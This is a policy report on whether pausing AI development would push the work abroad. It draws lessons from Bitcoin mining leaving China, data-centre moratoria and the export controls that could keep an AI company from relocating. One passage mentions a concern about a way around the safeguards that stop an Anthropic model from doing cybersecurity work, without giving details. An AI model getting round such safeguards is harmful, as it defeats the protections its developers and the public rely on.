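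A rule that binds only the exporter can work if no other country makes the product. That was true of tetraethyl lead (TEL) by 2010, but other countries still make most of the pesticides the EU has banned. The Rotterdam Convention gives importing countries a say, which protects a government that wants to refuse a shipment but does nothing for people whose government accepts it.

Trade penalties work only while member countries still have something that outsiders want. In 1987, the countries that negotiated the Montreal Protocol were major buyers of ozone-depleting chemicals and of products made with them. Countries that have already banned asbestos cannot threaten to stop buying it, so they would have to restrict trade in something else to pressure Russia or Kazakhstan. The export clause in the Sanders bill is similar to the Montreal trade limits, since countries without comparable rules would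 lose access to American AI chips.

### Factories are harder to control than goods

None of these rules would have stopped Amatex from building a mill in Mexico. An American import ban on asbestos cloth could have removed the company's reason to build there, but not every relocated factory sells to the country it left. The UN failed to agree on a code of practice for multinationals, which left the matter largely to national governments and the companies themselves.

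In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical that killed several thousand people within hours. Union Carbide made the same pesticide in West Virginia, and Castleman lists many ways the Indian plant was less safe, from its design to its staffing. After the disaster, large chemical companies announced that they applied the same standards everywhere, but Castleman objects that they take no responsibility for their suppliers and licensees.

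More than 150 clothing brands and retailers signed a legally binding accord after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,138 garment workers. The accord requires independent inspections of 1,800 factories, publication of the findings, and enough money from the brands to pay for repairs. Walmart and Gap refused to sign and set up voluntary programmes. The accord covers factories that the brands do not own, but a brand could avoid it by ordering from another country.

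Human Rights Watch proposes letting people harmed by exported pesticides sue the manufacturers and exporters in the companies' home countries. Lawsuits did much to end asbestos use in the United States, and a company that could face similar claims from abroad would save less by moving. But it could still sell the plant to a local owner, as Manville did with most of its asbestos business.

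## What happened when computing itself was restricted

Governments have also restricted computing, and these cases resemble a pause on AI more closely than an asbestos ban does. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and in 2026 American states and towns began halting data-centre projects in large numbers. The Chinese ban is the best measured of these cases because anyone can observe Bitcoin's total computing power.

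### How Bitcoin mining left China

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no central bank issues. Computers called miners compete to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the winner records the latest transactions and earns new bitcoin. The network's hashrate is its total guessing speed, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second.

The Bitcoin network does not record where mining machines are. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimates their location from the internet addresses miners use to connect to mining pools, whose members share their winnings. The pools that supply the data cover only 32 to 38% of the hashrate. The figures below come from Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*, Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, and the Cambridge Centre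 for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

| Share of world hashrate | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | about 0% reported | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

China announced its ban on Bitcoin mining in May 2021, and in June the world's hashrate fell by 38%. Rauchs notes that this was roughly China's share just before the crackdown, which suggests that Chinese miners switched off almost together. The network recovered quickly, nearing its earlier level by late December, at 194 EH/s, and reaching a record 248 EH/s in February 2022.

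Bitcoin's rules made a quick recovery likely. The network pays out the same amount of new bitcoin however many machines compete for it. When the Chinese machines shut down, each remaining machine earned a larger share, so adding more machines became profitable. AI has no such rule. If an AI company paused, its rivals could win its customers, but they would still have to build something those customers wanted.

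Much of the shift abroad had started before the ban. China's share fell by about 1.6 percentage points a month between September 2019 and April 2021. At that pace, it would have reached about 32% by January 2022 without a ban. The Cambridge estimate for that month was 21%, which suggests the ban accounts for about 11 of the 25 points China lost after April 2021.

The American figures also show a mixture of trend and displacement. US hashrate rose from 15.7 EH/s in January 2021 to 26.2 in June and 71.0 in January 2022. If it had kept rising by the same amount each month after June, it would have reached about 41 EH/s, and if by the same percentage, about 53. Between two-fifths and two-thirds of the increase after June was therefore above the earlier trend. Bitcoin's price, which hit a new high in November 2021, may explain some of this additional growth.

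### The miners who stayed

Reported Bitcoin mining in China fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22% of the world total in September. Miners could not have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks that many kept working in secret, using foreign proxy servers to hide their location, and switched to Chinese proxies as they grew more confident. They had a reason to switch because foreign proxies slow the connection, which can make a winning answer arrive too late to earn anything.

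Some of the growth that the Cambridge map showed abroad that summer was probably mining that had never left China. In August the map gave Ireland and Germany more than 4% each, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. The 38% drop in June did not depend on reported locations, so most Chinese machines did stop for a time.

China still mines a lot of bitcoin. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put its share of the global total at 14.1%, and Philpot's 2026 update of the same name put it at 12.2%, third behind the United States and Russia. The industry's survival is more certain than the size of its decline from Cambridge's estimate of 21.1% in January 2022, because Philpot works for Luxor, which sells services to miners and uses a different method from Cambridge's. He reports that enforcement in Xinjiang, in China's far west, is still reducing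 underground mining. Underground miners use electricity from outside the public grid and spread their machines over many small sites. A company training a frontier model would find this much harder to do, because it needs tens of thousands of chips working closely together.

Mining has also continued in Venezuela despite a ban. The government reaffirmed a nationwide ban in May 2026, yet Philpot's estimate of the country's hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s. The state does most of the mining, and a contributor to the site thinks the state probably expanded its operations while police pursued private miners.

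### Why the machines could move within months

Owners who moved their mines abroad had to collect machines scattered around China, test and clean them, pack and ship them, get them through customs and find somewhere to plug them in. The Business Standard's *Limited capacity, logistics to slow Chinese bitcoin miners' global shift* quoted a mining executive who expected none of the Chinese miners to be running abroad in June or July. Small miners found moving harder, because they had less cash for shipping and did not know whom to trust overseas.

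But these problems lasted only weeks or months. Miners could rent space, since housing other people's machines was already a common business. Compute North, which did this in Texas, Nebraska and South Dakota, brought forward its expansion plans as it received many Chinese enquiries. Lorries full of machines also crossed from China into Kazakhstan, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023). Some owners sold their machines instead, and a busy second-hand trade developed there. A machine sold this way would count as a competitor's expansion, although the sale added no new machine.

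Kazakhstan could not supply the electricity for long. By November 2021, the mining company Xive was closing a site in the south because of power shortages (McGregor, 2021, *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned*). The government raised taxes and began to pursue unregistered miners. Kazakh hashrate peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021 and had fallen to about 15 EH/s by mid-2026, when the country dropped out of Philpot's top ten. Like Mexico with battery recycling, Kazakhstan tightened its rules after receiving the industry, but it did so within months instead of years.

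The move also changed how much pollution each machine caused. The Cambridge researchers cite work by de Vries and colleagues suggesting that the Chinese ban worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) modelled bans elsewhere and estimated that a fully effective one in Kazakhstan would cut global emissions by about 3.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, while one in New York would raise them by about 1.5 million. Emissions can rise only if the mining moves to places with dirtier electricity, so the model implies leakage of harm above 100% for New York.

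### Singapore, Johor and Batam

Developers who could not build in Singapore during its moratorium could turn to the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, or the Indonesian island of Batam, a short ferry ride south. Both are near enough to serve Singapore's banks and companies with little extra delay. Geography alone makes it plausible that companies built elsewhere during the halt, as Purser argues.

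Malaysia now has more than half of the data-centre capacity under construction in south-east Asia, according to figures from the consultancy DC Byte in Infobae's *Google invertirá USD 15.000 millones en Malasia para centros de datos* (2026). *Google вложит $15 млрд в дата-центры Малайзии* (2026) puts the planned total at more than 6 gigawatts and lists nearness to Singapore, low costs and good infrastructure as the country's attractions. Fakti.bg's *Google to Invest $15 Billion in Malaysia*, which draws on the Associated Press, mentions cheap land, spare power and tax incentives.

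Singapore's halt cannot explain most of that. The United States will have about 64 GW by the end of 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs forecast cited in wallstreetONLINE's *Politischer Widerstand wächst*. A crowded city-state would not have housed nearly a tenth as much, whatever its approval policy. The big plans also came late. Google announced its first $2 billion for Malaysia in 2024, two years after Singapore's halt ended, and chose sites around Kuala Lumpur, a few hundred kilometres from Singapore.

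The halt may still have determined where the first projects went. Early customers in Johor and Batam would have given power companies a reason to extend their lines and local officials a reason to welcome the next developer, and those effects would outlast the halt. Calculating a leakage rate would require estimates of how much capacity Singapore would have approved in those three years and how much of it developers built in Johor and Batam instead. Johor's growth since 2019 is not enough to estimate either.

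The local costs have moved more visibly. Batam residents have complained of interrupted water supplies as data centres expand there.

### American halts in 2026

New York was the first large American state to act. Governor Hochul's order of 14 July withholds permits from the very largest ("hyperscale") data centre projects until July 2027 unless they pass an environmental and economic review. The order pre-empted a stricter moratorium that the state legislature had passed in June, according to EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*.

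Texas, which had courted the industry, followed within weeks. Governor Greg Abbott paused new connections to the electricity grid and told the state's environmental regulator not to issue permits for data centres. The law firm Bracewell expects the permit pause to last until the grid operator finishes a review in mid-December. Hundreds of towns and counties have adopted their own moratoria, most of which freeze new applications for a limited time.

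The best measurement of their effect so far comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which checked each active restriction against its records of thousands of projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports the results:

| Capacity | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Due to open in the United States in 2027 | 38 |
| Planned in areas with a moratorium | about 21 |
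| Likely delayed by local moratoria | about 1.5 |
| Likely delayed by New York's order | 0.8 |

The moratoria would delay about 2.3 GW, or 6% of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027. The total leaves out Texas. Most moratoria do not cancel existing approvals, so they do not affect projects already under construction. They also apply only within town limits. SpaceX plans a data centre on land that Brownsville, Texas, had removed from its city limits, so the city's moratorium does not apply there. Michigan's 45 moratoria affect practically no planned capacity. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, a township adopted a pause before the developer NorthPoint had filed for an exception, and the project slipped into the following year.

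Other counts show much more disruption to projects. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, found 75 projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. Gerke, in *Amerikas KI-Goldrausch verliert an Schwung*, cites a consultancy's count of at least 47 large projects delayed, cancelled or blocked during the year. Unlike SemiAnalysis's audit, these totals do not try to isolate the effect of moratoria. But that audit also supports SemiAnalysis's own forecast, which had barely changed in a year, and 2027 is early to look for an effect. A data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, so permits refused in mid-2026 will mostly reduce the number of data centres opening in 2028.

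Projects were slipping long before the halts. David Goldman (2026), in the CNN report *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*, cites Goldman Sachs figures that about 72% of scheduled capacity has historically opened on time, but only about half will between now and 2028. Chips, building materials and electrical equipment are all in short supply. Sims (2026), in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, reports Sightline Climate's estimate that 30 to 50% of the year's projects would be late or cancelled, mainly for lack of power and equipment. Attributing every late project to the moratoria would overstate their effect several times over.

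### What the November elections changed

On 3 November voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* counts 41, with voters favouring new limits in 40 of them. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counts 44 successful restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. Many were narrower than a ban. A common version caps a project's electricity demand at 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days.

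The new governors may matter more. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in Texas, has called for an immediate statewide moratorium, which developers could not escape by moving to another town. In *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count six winning governors who support moratoria and say the result threatens 41% of the country's data centres still awaiting construction. They write for More Perfect Union, an advocacy group that welcomed the result. A similar number appears in a CoinGape headline, *Goldman Sachs Warns Democratic Wins Could Threaten 45% of US Data Center*.

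Neither figure is a forecast of lost capacity. In the SemiAnalysis audit, only about a ninth of the capacity in moratorium areas faced a delay. At that rate, 45% exposure would mean about 5% delayed, although statewide halts would probably delay more. Much of the planned capacity was also never likely to be built. The Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects only 180 of the 565 GW now planned to be built over the next decade. Developers apply in several places at once and build in one, so many of the threatened projects are duplicates that they would have dropped anyway.

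Blocked projects will probably move within the United States first. Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America's Data Centers*, expects some states to lose investment to others, at higher cost and with longer waits for electricity. Companies can also convert existing buildings. Publicly traded Bitcoin miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts to host AI and similar computing at sites where they already have land and power. A halt on new construction might not cover these conversions, and would make the sites more valuable.

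### Google's plan for Malaysia

On 4 November, the day after the elections, Google announced that it would invest $15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028, according to Reuters' *Google to invest US$15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028*. It will build new campuses in the states of Selangor and Negeri Sembilan. The timing does not show that the elections caused the announcement.

There is good evidence that the American vote did not prompt Google's plan in Malaysia. Google had announced a $160 million reservoir and treatment works in Negeri Sembilan on 2 November, before Americans voted, and its first Malaysian campus was already running. The plan also includes a partnership with the national electricity company and conditions set by the Malaysian government, which would have taken time to negotiate. Growing American opposition over the previous year or two may have made Google keener to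 build abroad, but Malaysia's attractions could explain the decision just as well.

The sum is also small by American standards. AI infrastructure costs roughly $8 million to $15 million per megawatt, according to CoinShares figures that Frances cites in *Bitcoin News Today*. If Google spent the entire $15 billion at those prices, it would get between 1 and 1.9 GW over two years, while SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW to open in the United States in 2027 alone.

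Malaysia is also limiting new data centres. Its deputy prime minister told parliament in July that data centres would use a third of the country's energy by 2035, and the government said it would approve only projects with enough electricity and water. In October a Finnish regulator ordered Google to stop work at two sites until it had completed environmental assessments. Other governments are hearing much the same complaints as American ones, which limits how much a developer gains by leaving the United States.

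### Mining coins, training models and serving users

Bitcoin mining is among the easiest kinds of computing to relocate, so its quick recovery is a poor guide to how AI would respond to restrictions. The two differ mainly in how interruption and distance affect the work and in what equipment they need.

| | Mining bitcoin | Training a model | Answering users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it stop at short notice? | Yes, almost at once | With difficulty | No, users are waiting |
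| Does distance from users matter? | No | No | Somewhat |
| Cost of the site per megawatt | $0.7m to $1m | $8m to $15m | $8m to $15m |
| Equipment | Mining machines | Large clusters of the newest AI chips | AI chips, often in smaller groups |
| What a thief could take | Little beyond the machines | An unreleased model | A finished model |

A cryptocurrency miner can use cheap, unreliable electricity and switch off when the grid is short of power. Luxor's Ethan Vera says AI data centres cannot yet do this. They need uninterrupted power, and some American projects face waits of up to seven years for a grid connection. A country with plenty of land and favourable rules could still be unable to host AI data centres if it lacks that power.

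Distance matters little for training because no users are waiting for a response, so a company could in principle train a model in Malaysia and sell it in Ohio. Serving users is harder to move abroad, but easier than developers sometimes suggest. Sending a question from California to Malaysia and back adds perhaps a fifth of a second, which few people would notice in an answer that takes several seconds to write. The delay matters more for live speech or for software that makes many short requests in a row.

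The equipment is a bigger obstacle. Chinese miners already owned their machines and could truck them over a border. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes virtually all the leading AI chips. They are scarce everywhere, and taking them abroad can require the American government's permission. A company moving its training would have to either ship a cluster it was still using, losing months of work, or wait for new chips.

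Some destinations are also a security risk. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. After American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 damaged Iran's power supply, bitcoin mining there quickly fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 and had not recovered by the summer. Miners lost income, but they could wait for the grid to return or sell their machines. An AI company in that position could lose a model it had spent months training, or someone could steal it.

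## Whether AI companies could leave a country that paused them

Bitcoin miners left China with their machines, and the Chinese government had little reason to stop them because it wanted the mining gone. If a government paused AI because it feared the technology, it would have a reason to stop AI companies from taking their machines abroad, since a dangerous model built there could still do harm at home.

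Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in February 2026 that the United States could easily stop a leading AI company from moving abroad and probably would. The argument concerns a company that wants to escape the US government's control altogether because it is so unhappy with American politics or regulation, perhaps including rules meant to prevent a catastrophe. A company that moved its headquarters to Europe but kept renting data centres in Virginia would still be under that control, because the government could order the data centres' owner to cut it off.

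The company would therefore need to take four things with it. One is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

| What would have to move | How the US government could stop it | What could still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse an export licence | Nothing on the scale needed, but the company could put its next chips abroad |
| Money | Freeze assets and block payments | Employees' private savings |
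| Model weights and know-how | Require a licence, or block the transfer | Whatever employees remember |
| Staff | Hardly at all | Anyone willing to emigrate |

### The two laws that could hold a company

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require companies to get a licence from the Commerce Department to export certain civilian goods, software and technology. They already cover advanced AI chips, and the president can add items without asking Congress. A company can break the rules without selling anything, because shipping its own chips to its own building in another country counts as exporting them. The government has used the regulations to cut off supplies to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Redwood Research expects the government could do the same to an AI company that had left, by threatening to cut chip manufacturers off from the American equipment and software they use.

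The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would be most useful for cutting off a departing company's money. Once the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Even a company that left all its chips behind would have to rent offices and sign contracts with foreigners, and the president could forbid these deals. The company would also lose its American investors and every international bank that wants to keep doing business in the United States, so it might struggle to pay salaries.

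Breaking either law can lead to prison. Redwood Research also thinks secrecy would be impossible. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier company would need to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of its employees would know about the plan.

IEEPA is the shakier of the two laws for this purpose. It requires a threat that comes largely from outside the United States, and the company would be American, so the president would have to point to what foreign governments might do with its technology. The act also exempts "information or informational materials", which helped TikTok fight off a ban in 2020. A company might argue that model weights qualify. Courts have ruled against tariffs that Trump imposed under the act, but Redwood Research considers that a very different case, because tariffs are taxes and a block on a transaction is not.

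### How Commerce put two AI models under licence

Redwood Research wrote that moving a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal. This argument was weakest for AI model weights, because the government was not enforcing any rule that covered them at the time. The Biden administration had issued one in January 2025, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. That included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from doing cybersecurity work. It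 could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Two weeks later Lutnick let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. By then Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

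Anthropic was not trying to leave, so this case did not test relocation. But a company that copied its weights to a foreign data centre would have broken the same order, so the president evidently can forbid such a move within a day.

The order may not have been lawful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out several doubts:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology.
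- It had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet, without giving them the technology or source code, was not an export.
- One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet his order covered the whole world.

A customer with employees in Canada sued. In a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of the House of Representatives also asked whether the department had skipped a legally required process of consultation and public notice. These objections would do little to help a company trying to leave the country. The strongest of them concerns customers who use a model remotely, whereas moving the weights abroad transfers the technology itself. A court case would also take far longer than the government needs to send a letter.

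Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Export law could therefore make it harder for companies to leave and also give the government a crude way to control model releases.

### Why a pause makes leaving more attractive

Redwood Research argues that even a company that left the US and abandoned its American assets would lose its place among the leaders, because it would have to rebuild while its American rivals carried on. Under a national pause, those rivals would have stopped too, so the company would only have to stay ahead of foreign developers. It might accept large losses for the chance to be the one American firm still training. Leaving would therefore do it much less commercial damage during a pause, though the legal barriers would be the same.

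#### Staff

Engineers can emigrate, and some already do. Mistral, the leading French AI company, recruits heavily from American firms, and its founders came from Meta and Google DeepMind. The US government has not objected. Redwood Research doubts that engineers' knowledge alone is enough to compete with American companies, which is plausible while those companies keep improving their models but less so once they have stopped. A training pause would also leave many specialists with less work at once, so foreign laboratories could hire in a few months people who would normally have moved over years.

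Those specialists would arrive without the model weights or the chips, so their departure would do more to speed up foreign developers than to move an American company abroad. If many left at once, they might also provoke the government in a way that the few leaving now do not.

#### The next data centre

Existing chips make up a smaller share of a growing company's computing power each year. If a company doubles its computing power annually, then after two years three-quarters of its capacity will consist of chips it did not own at the start. It could leave the old machines where they are and put the new ones in another country, if it could get licences for them.

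Large American companies already build abroad for ordinary reasons. Microsoft plans to invest $17.5 billion in India between 2026 and 2029, according to NDTV's *Microsoft Defends Overseas Data Centres After Trump Threatens Penalties*, and Meta and Anthropic have plans for Canada, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*. A speaker in an interview published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours said that companies mainly build abroad to get sites running faster, but that laboratories might also want protection against a political backlash in the United States. Redwood Research replies that Microsoft, Amazon and Google still have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, and that the government would strongly resist even a gradual shift.

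A company that built data centres abroad would still be American, which is the main limit on how much it could gain. A data centre in Malaysia would get around a ban on training runs above some size on American soil, but not a ban that covered American companies wherever their computers were. Congress could therefore make a training pause apply to American companies abroad, unlike the dust limits that Amatex escaped.

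#### Whether the government would use its powers

A government may also choose not to use its power to stop companies from leaving. The Trump administration has permitted sales of some American AI chips to China, which makes it harder to believe that it would stop an AI company from moving to a friendly country. Redwood Research gives three reasons why chip sales are different from a company's departure. The profits from chip sales stay in the United States, the sales make other countries depend on American technology, and the government can end the sales later, whereas it would struggle to bring back a company that had left.

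All three reasons apply to a company leaving entirely, but much less to an American company building a new data centre abroad, because the profits would stay American and the government could refuse licences for the next shipment of chips. An administration could therefore block a complete departure but approve gradual expansion abroad, even though the expansion is more likely to cause leakage.

Redwood Research's evidence of political will also comes mostly from officials who want the United States to lead in AI. The White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative" in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Officials with this view would oppose a pause. If Congress imposed one anyway, they would more likely press for its repeal than let the companies leave, but they might not work hard to enforce it abroad.

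### Earlier threats to leave

Redwood Research says that AI companies have already used the prospect of relocation to resist regulation. In the best-known case, an American company threatened to withdraw its product from Europe, not to relocate. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in London that the company would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act and would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU passed the act in 2024 with duties for general-purpose models like OpenAI's, and the company stayed, opened an office in Dublin and signed the EU's code of practice for such models.

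OpenAI gave a milder warning in 2024, writing that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs elsewhere. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he gave different reasons, and many others had also opposed it. He signed a narrower safety law a year later. In October 2025 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that OpenAI had committed to stay in California as part of an agreement over its corporate restructuring.

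Anthropic had more reason than most to consider leaving in 2026. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, recounts how the Department of War threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act during a dispute over Anthropic's terms of service, then named the company a supply-chain risk in February. The export order followed in June. Anthropic negotiated both times and stayed. It had just filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that had topped $900 billion, and a company about to raise money from a country's investors is closely tied to that country.

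These cases are few, and none involved a ban on a company's main business. They suggest that companies can easily threaten to leave but seldom follow through. The threat can still work, as it did for the companies that won a weaker workers' compensation law in New York in 1935. A state government cannot stop a company from moving to the next state, so it has to guess whether the company is bluffing. The federal government has less need to guess because it can refuse the licence.

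### The export clause in the moratorium bill

The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez tries to prevent leakage with an export ban. Sanders's office said the ban would "stop a global race" to build an AI that destroys the planet or to be the first country to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs.

The bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable rules from the day it became law. The ban would cover chips and nearly anything containing them, if the buyer meant to use them in an AI data centre or otherwise to train or run models at scale. A site that did not train or run models at scale could still count as an AI data centre if it drew more than 20 megawatts and had the power supply or liquid cooling that dense AI equipment needs.

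The bill in the U.S. Congress would make relocation harder in three ways. It has no exception for an American company's own foreign sites, so a company could not equip a new data centre abroad. It also bans transfers within a foreign country, so a company could not buy chips that were already there. Finally, it requires the Secretary to prohibit the exports, which would leave an unsympathetic administration less room to grant licences than it has under existing rules, although the administration would still decide which foreign laws were comparable.

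The clause has gaps as well. It does not mention money, staff or weights, and it does not stop an American developer from renting a foreign data centre that already has its chips, because renting moves no hardware. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology through cloud services. It had not become law by 22 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). The act is aimed at foreign users of restricted chips, not at American companies that rent them abroad to avoid a pause.

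Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) called its passage unlikely in the current Congress, and Modern Action, a website that explains legislation, lists it as still in committee. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump could veto it.

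### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

At a White House news conference on 20 November, President Trump said, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries." He then said that they could, but that he would put "a tremendous tax on them", according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026). He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them". The Associated Press reported the same remarks in ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026), and noted that he gave no details and had not yet told his own officials.

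He mentioned one project, a data centre in Finland, and said he would not let it proceed. TechRadar, relying on the BBC, identified it as part of a $15 billion plan by Google. Finland's regulator had already halted Google's work at two sites.

As of late November this was only a threat, and Trump had not named a tax rate, a start date or the legal power he would use. Two days after the news conference, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that he had not spoken to the president about it. He understood Trump to be worried about a large transfer of technology abroad, like the earlier move of chip manufacturing.

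Only Congress can impose a tax, and the court ruling against Trump's tariffs makes it doubtful that he could use IEEPA to create one himself. An outright ban would be easier to defend, since he could refuse export licences for the chips. The Commerce Department took a step in that direction on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026). It began to require licences for advanced AI chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

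Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was willing to discuss keeping the training of the most advanced models in the United States. He objected to treating every data centre alike, because most provide ordinary cloud services, and said Microsoft could not serve Helsinki from New Jersey. Microsoft has billions of dollars at stake, and many uses could tolerate the delay across the Atlantic, but European customers may also face rules about where their data can be stored. A government worried about dangerous new models could treat training and serving users separately, barring American companies from training abroad while letting them serve foreign users from local sites.

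Trump wants to protect the American lead, while the Sanders bill's sponsors want to slow the race. Yet a ban on building abroad would close the main way around a moratorium at home. If both were in force, American companies could not build new data centres anywhere. Trump's penalty would fall on American companies, so a Gulf or Malaysian firm could still build a site and rent it to them, whereas the bill's clause applies to the hardware regardless of who owns the building.

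### What a smaller country could hold on to

Most of this depends on the pausing country being the United States. Britain's leading AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London but has belonged to an American company since 2014. If Britain alone paused frontier training, Google could assign the next model to its teams in California and ask its London researchers to transfer or work on something else. It already has the money and the weights, and probably most of the chips, in the United States.

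Britain requires licences to export sensitive technology, and it can block acquisitions on national security grounds. In 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing camera technology to a Chinese company. These powers work best before a foreign owner has the technology, and DeepMind has been foreign-owned for more than a decade. Britain also lacks the leverage that the United States has over international banks and chip manufacturers.

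Britain's main leverage over Google would be the researchers who live there. Some DeepMind researchers would refuse to leave London, because of their families or because they agreed with the pause, and Google would lose their work for as long as the pause lasted. A British law could also forbid residents to work remotely on frontier training. This would slow Google somewhat, but Britain might lose many of its best researchers.

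If the Commerce Department sent Google the letter it sent Anthropic, DeepMind's non-American staff in London would lose access to the company's newest models until Washington relented. The British government could not do the same to Google's staff in California. France would have more control over Mistral, whose headquarters and founders are French, but Mistral also relies on chips that the United States can withhold.

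A smaller state could still impose a release control. Google might accept a British review of its models to keep selling in Britain, although the British market is much smaller than the EU's and easier to give up.

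## What the concentration of AI chips changes

The US government could keep an AI company from moving abroad, or put pressure on a foreign one such as Mistral, largely because advanced chips are hard to get without its consent. Today most AI chips are in one country, a few companies own them, and only a few companies can make them. Each of these kinds of concentration helps a pause in a different way.

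### Where the chips are

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China had 15%, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's newer estimates rely on customs records, which are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. China's share has not necessarily fallen, since the older figure covers identified clusters and the newer one covers deliveries.

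The American share of new compute rose from 60 to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarises Epoch's data. China received 18% of the chips by number, but many were weaker models, so they made up less than 10% of the computing power.

If the United States stopped installing new chips and factories kept making them at the same rate, other countries would have to install about four and a half times as many as they do now to use them all. Few have the spare electricity, so at first many chips would probably go unsold or unmade. But unsold chips would get cheaper, and foreign buyers would take more of them, as with fuel. A data-centre moratorium without an export control would therefore cause some leakage even if no American company built anything abroad.

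Other rich countries have little compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, puts the European Union's share below 5%. The major AI data centres that European operators have publicly reported appear to have less computing power combined than the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known AI clusters in operation.

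### Who owns them

Researchers count AI chips in "H100-equivalents", the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022. A newer chip that does 2.3 times as many operations counts as 2.3. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, also from Epoch AI, puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

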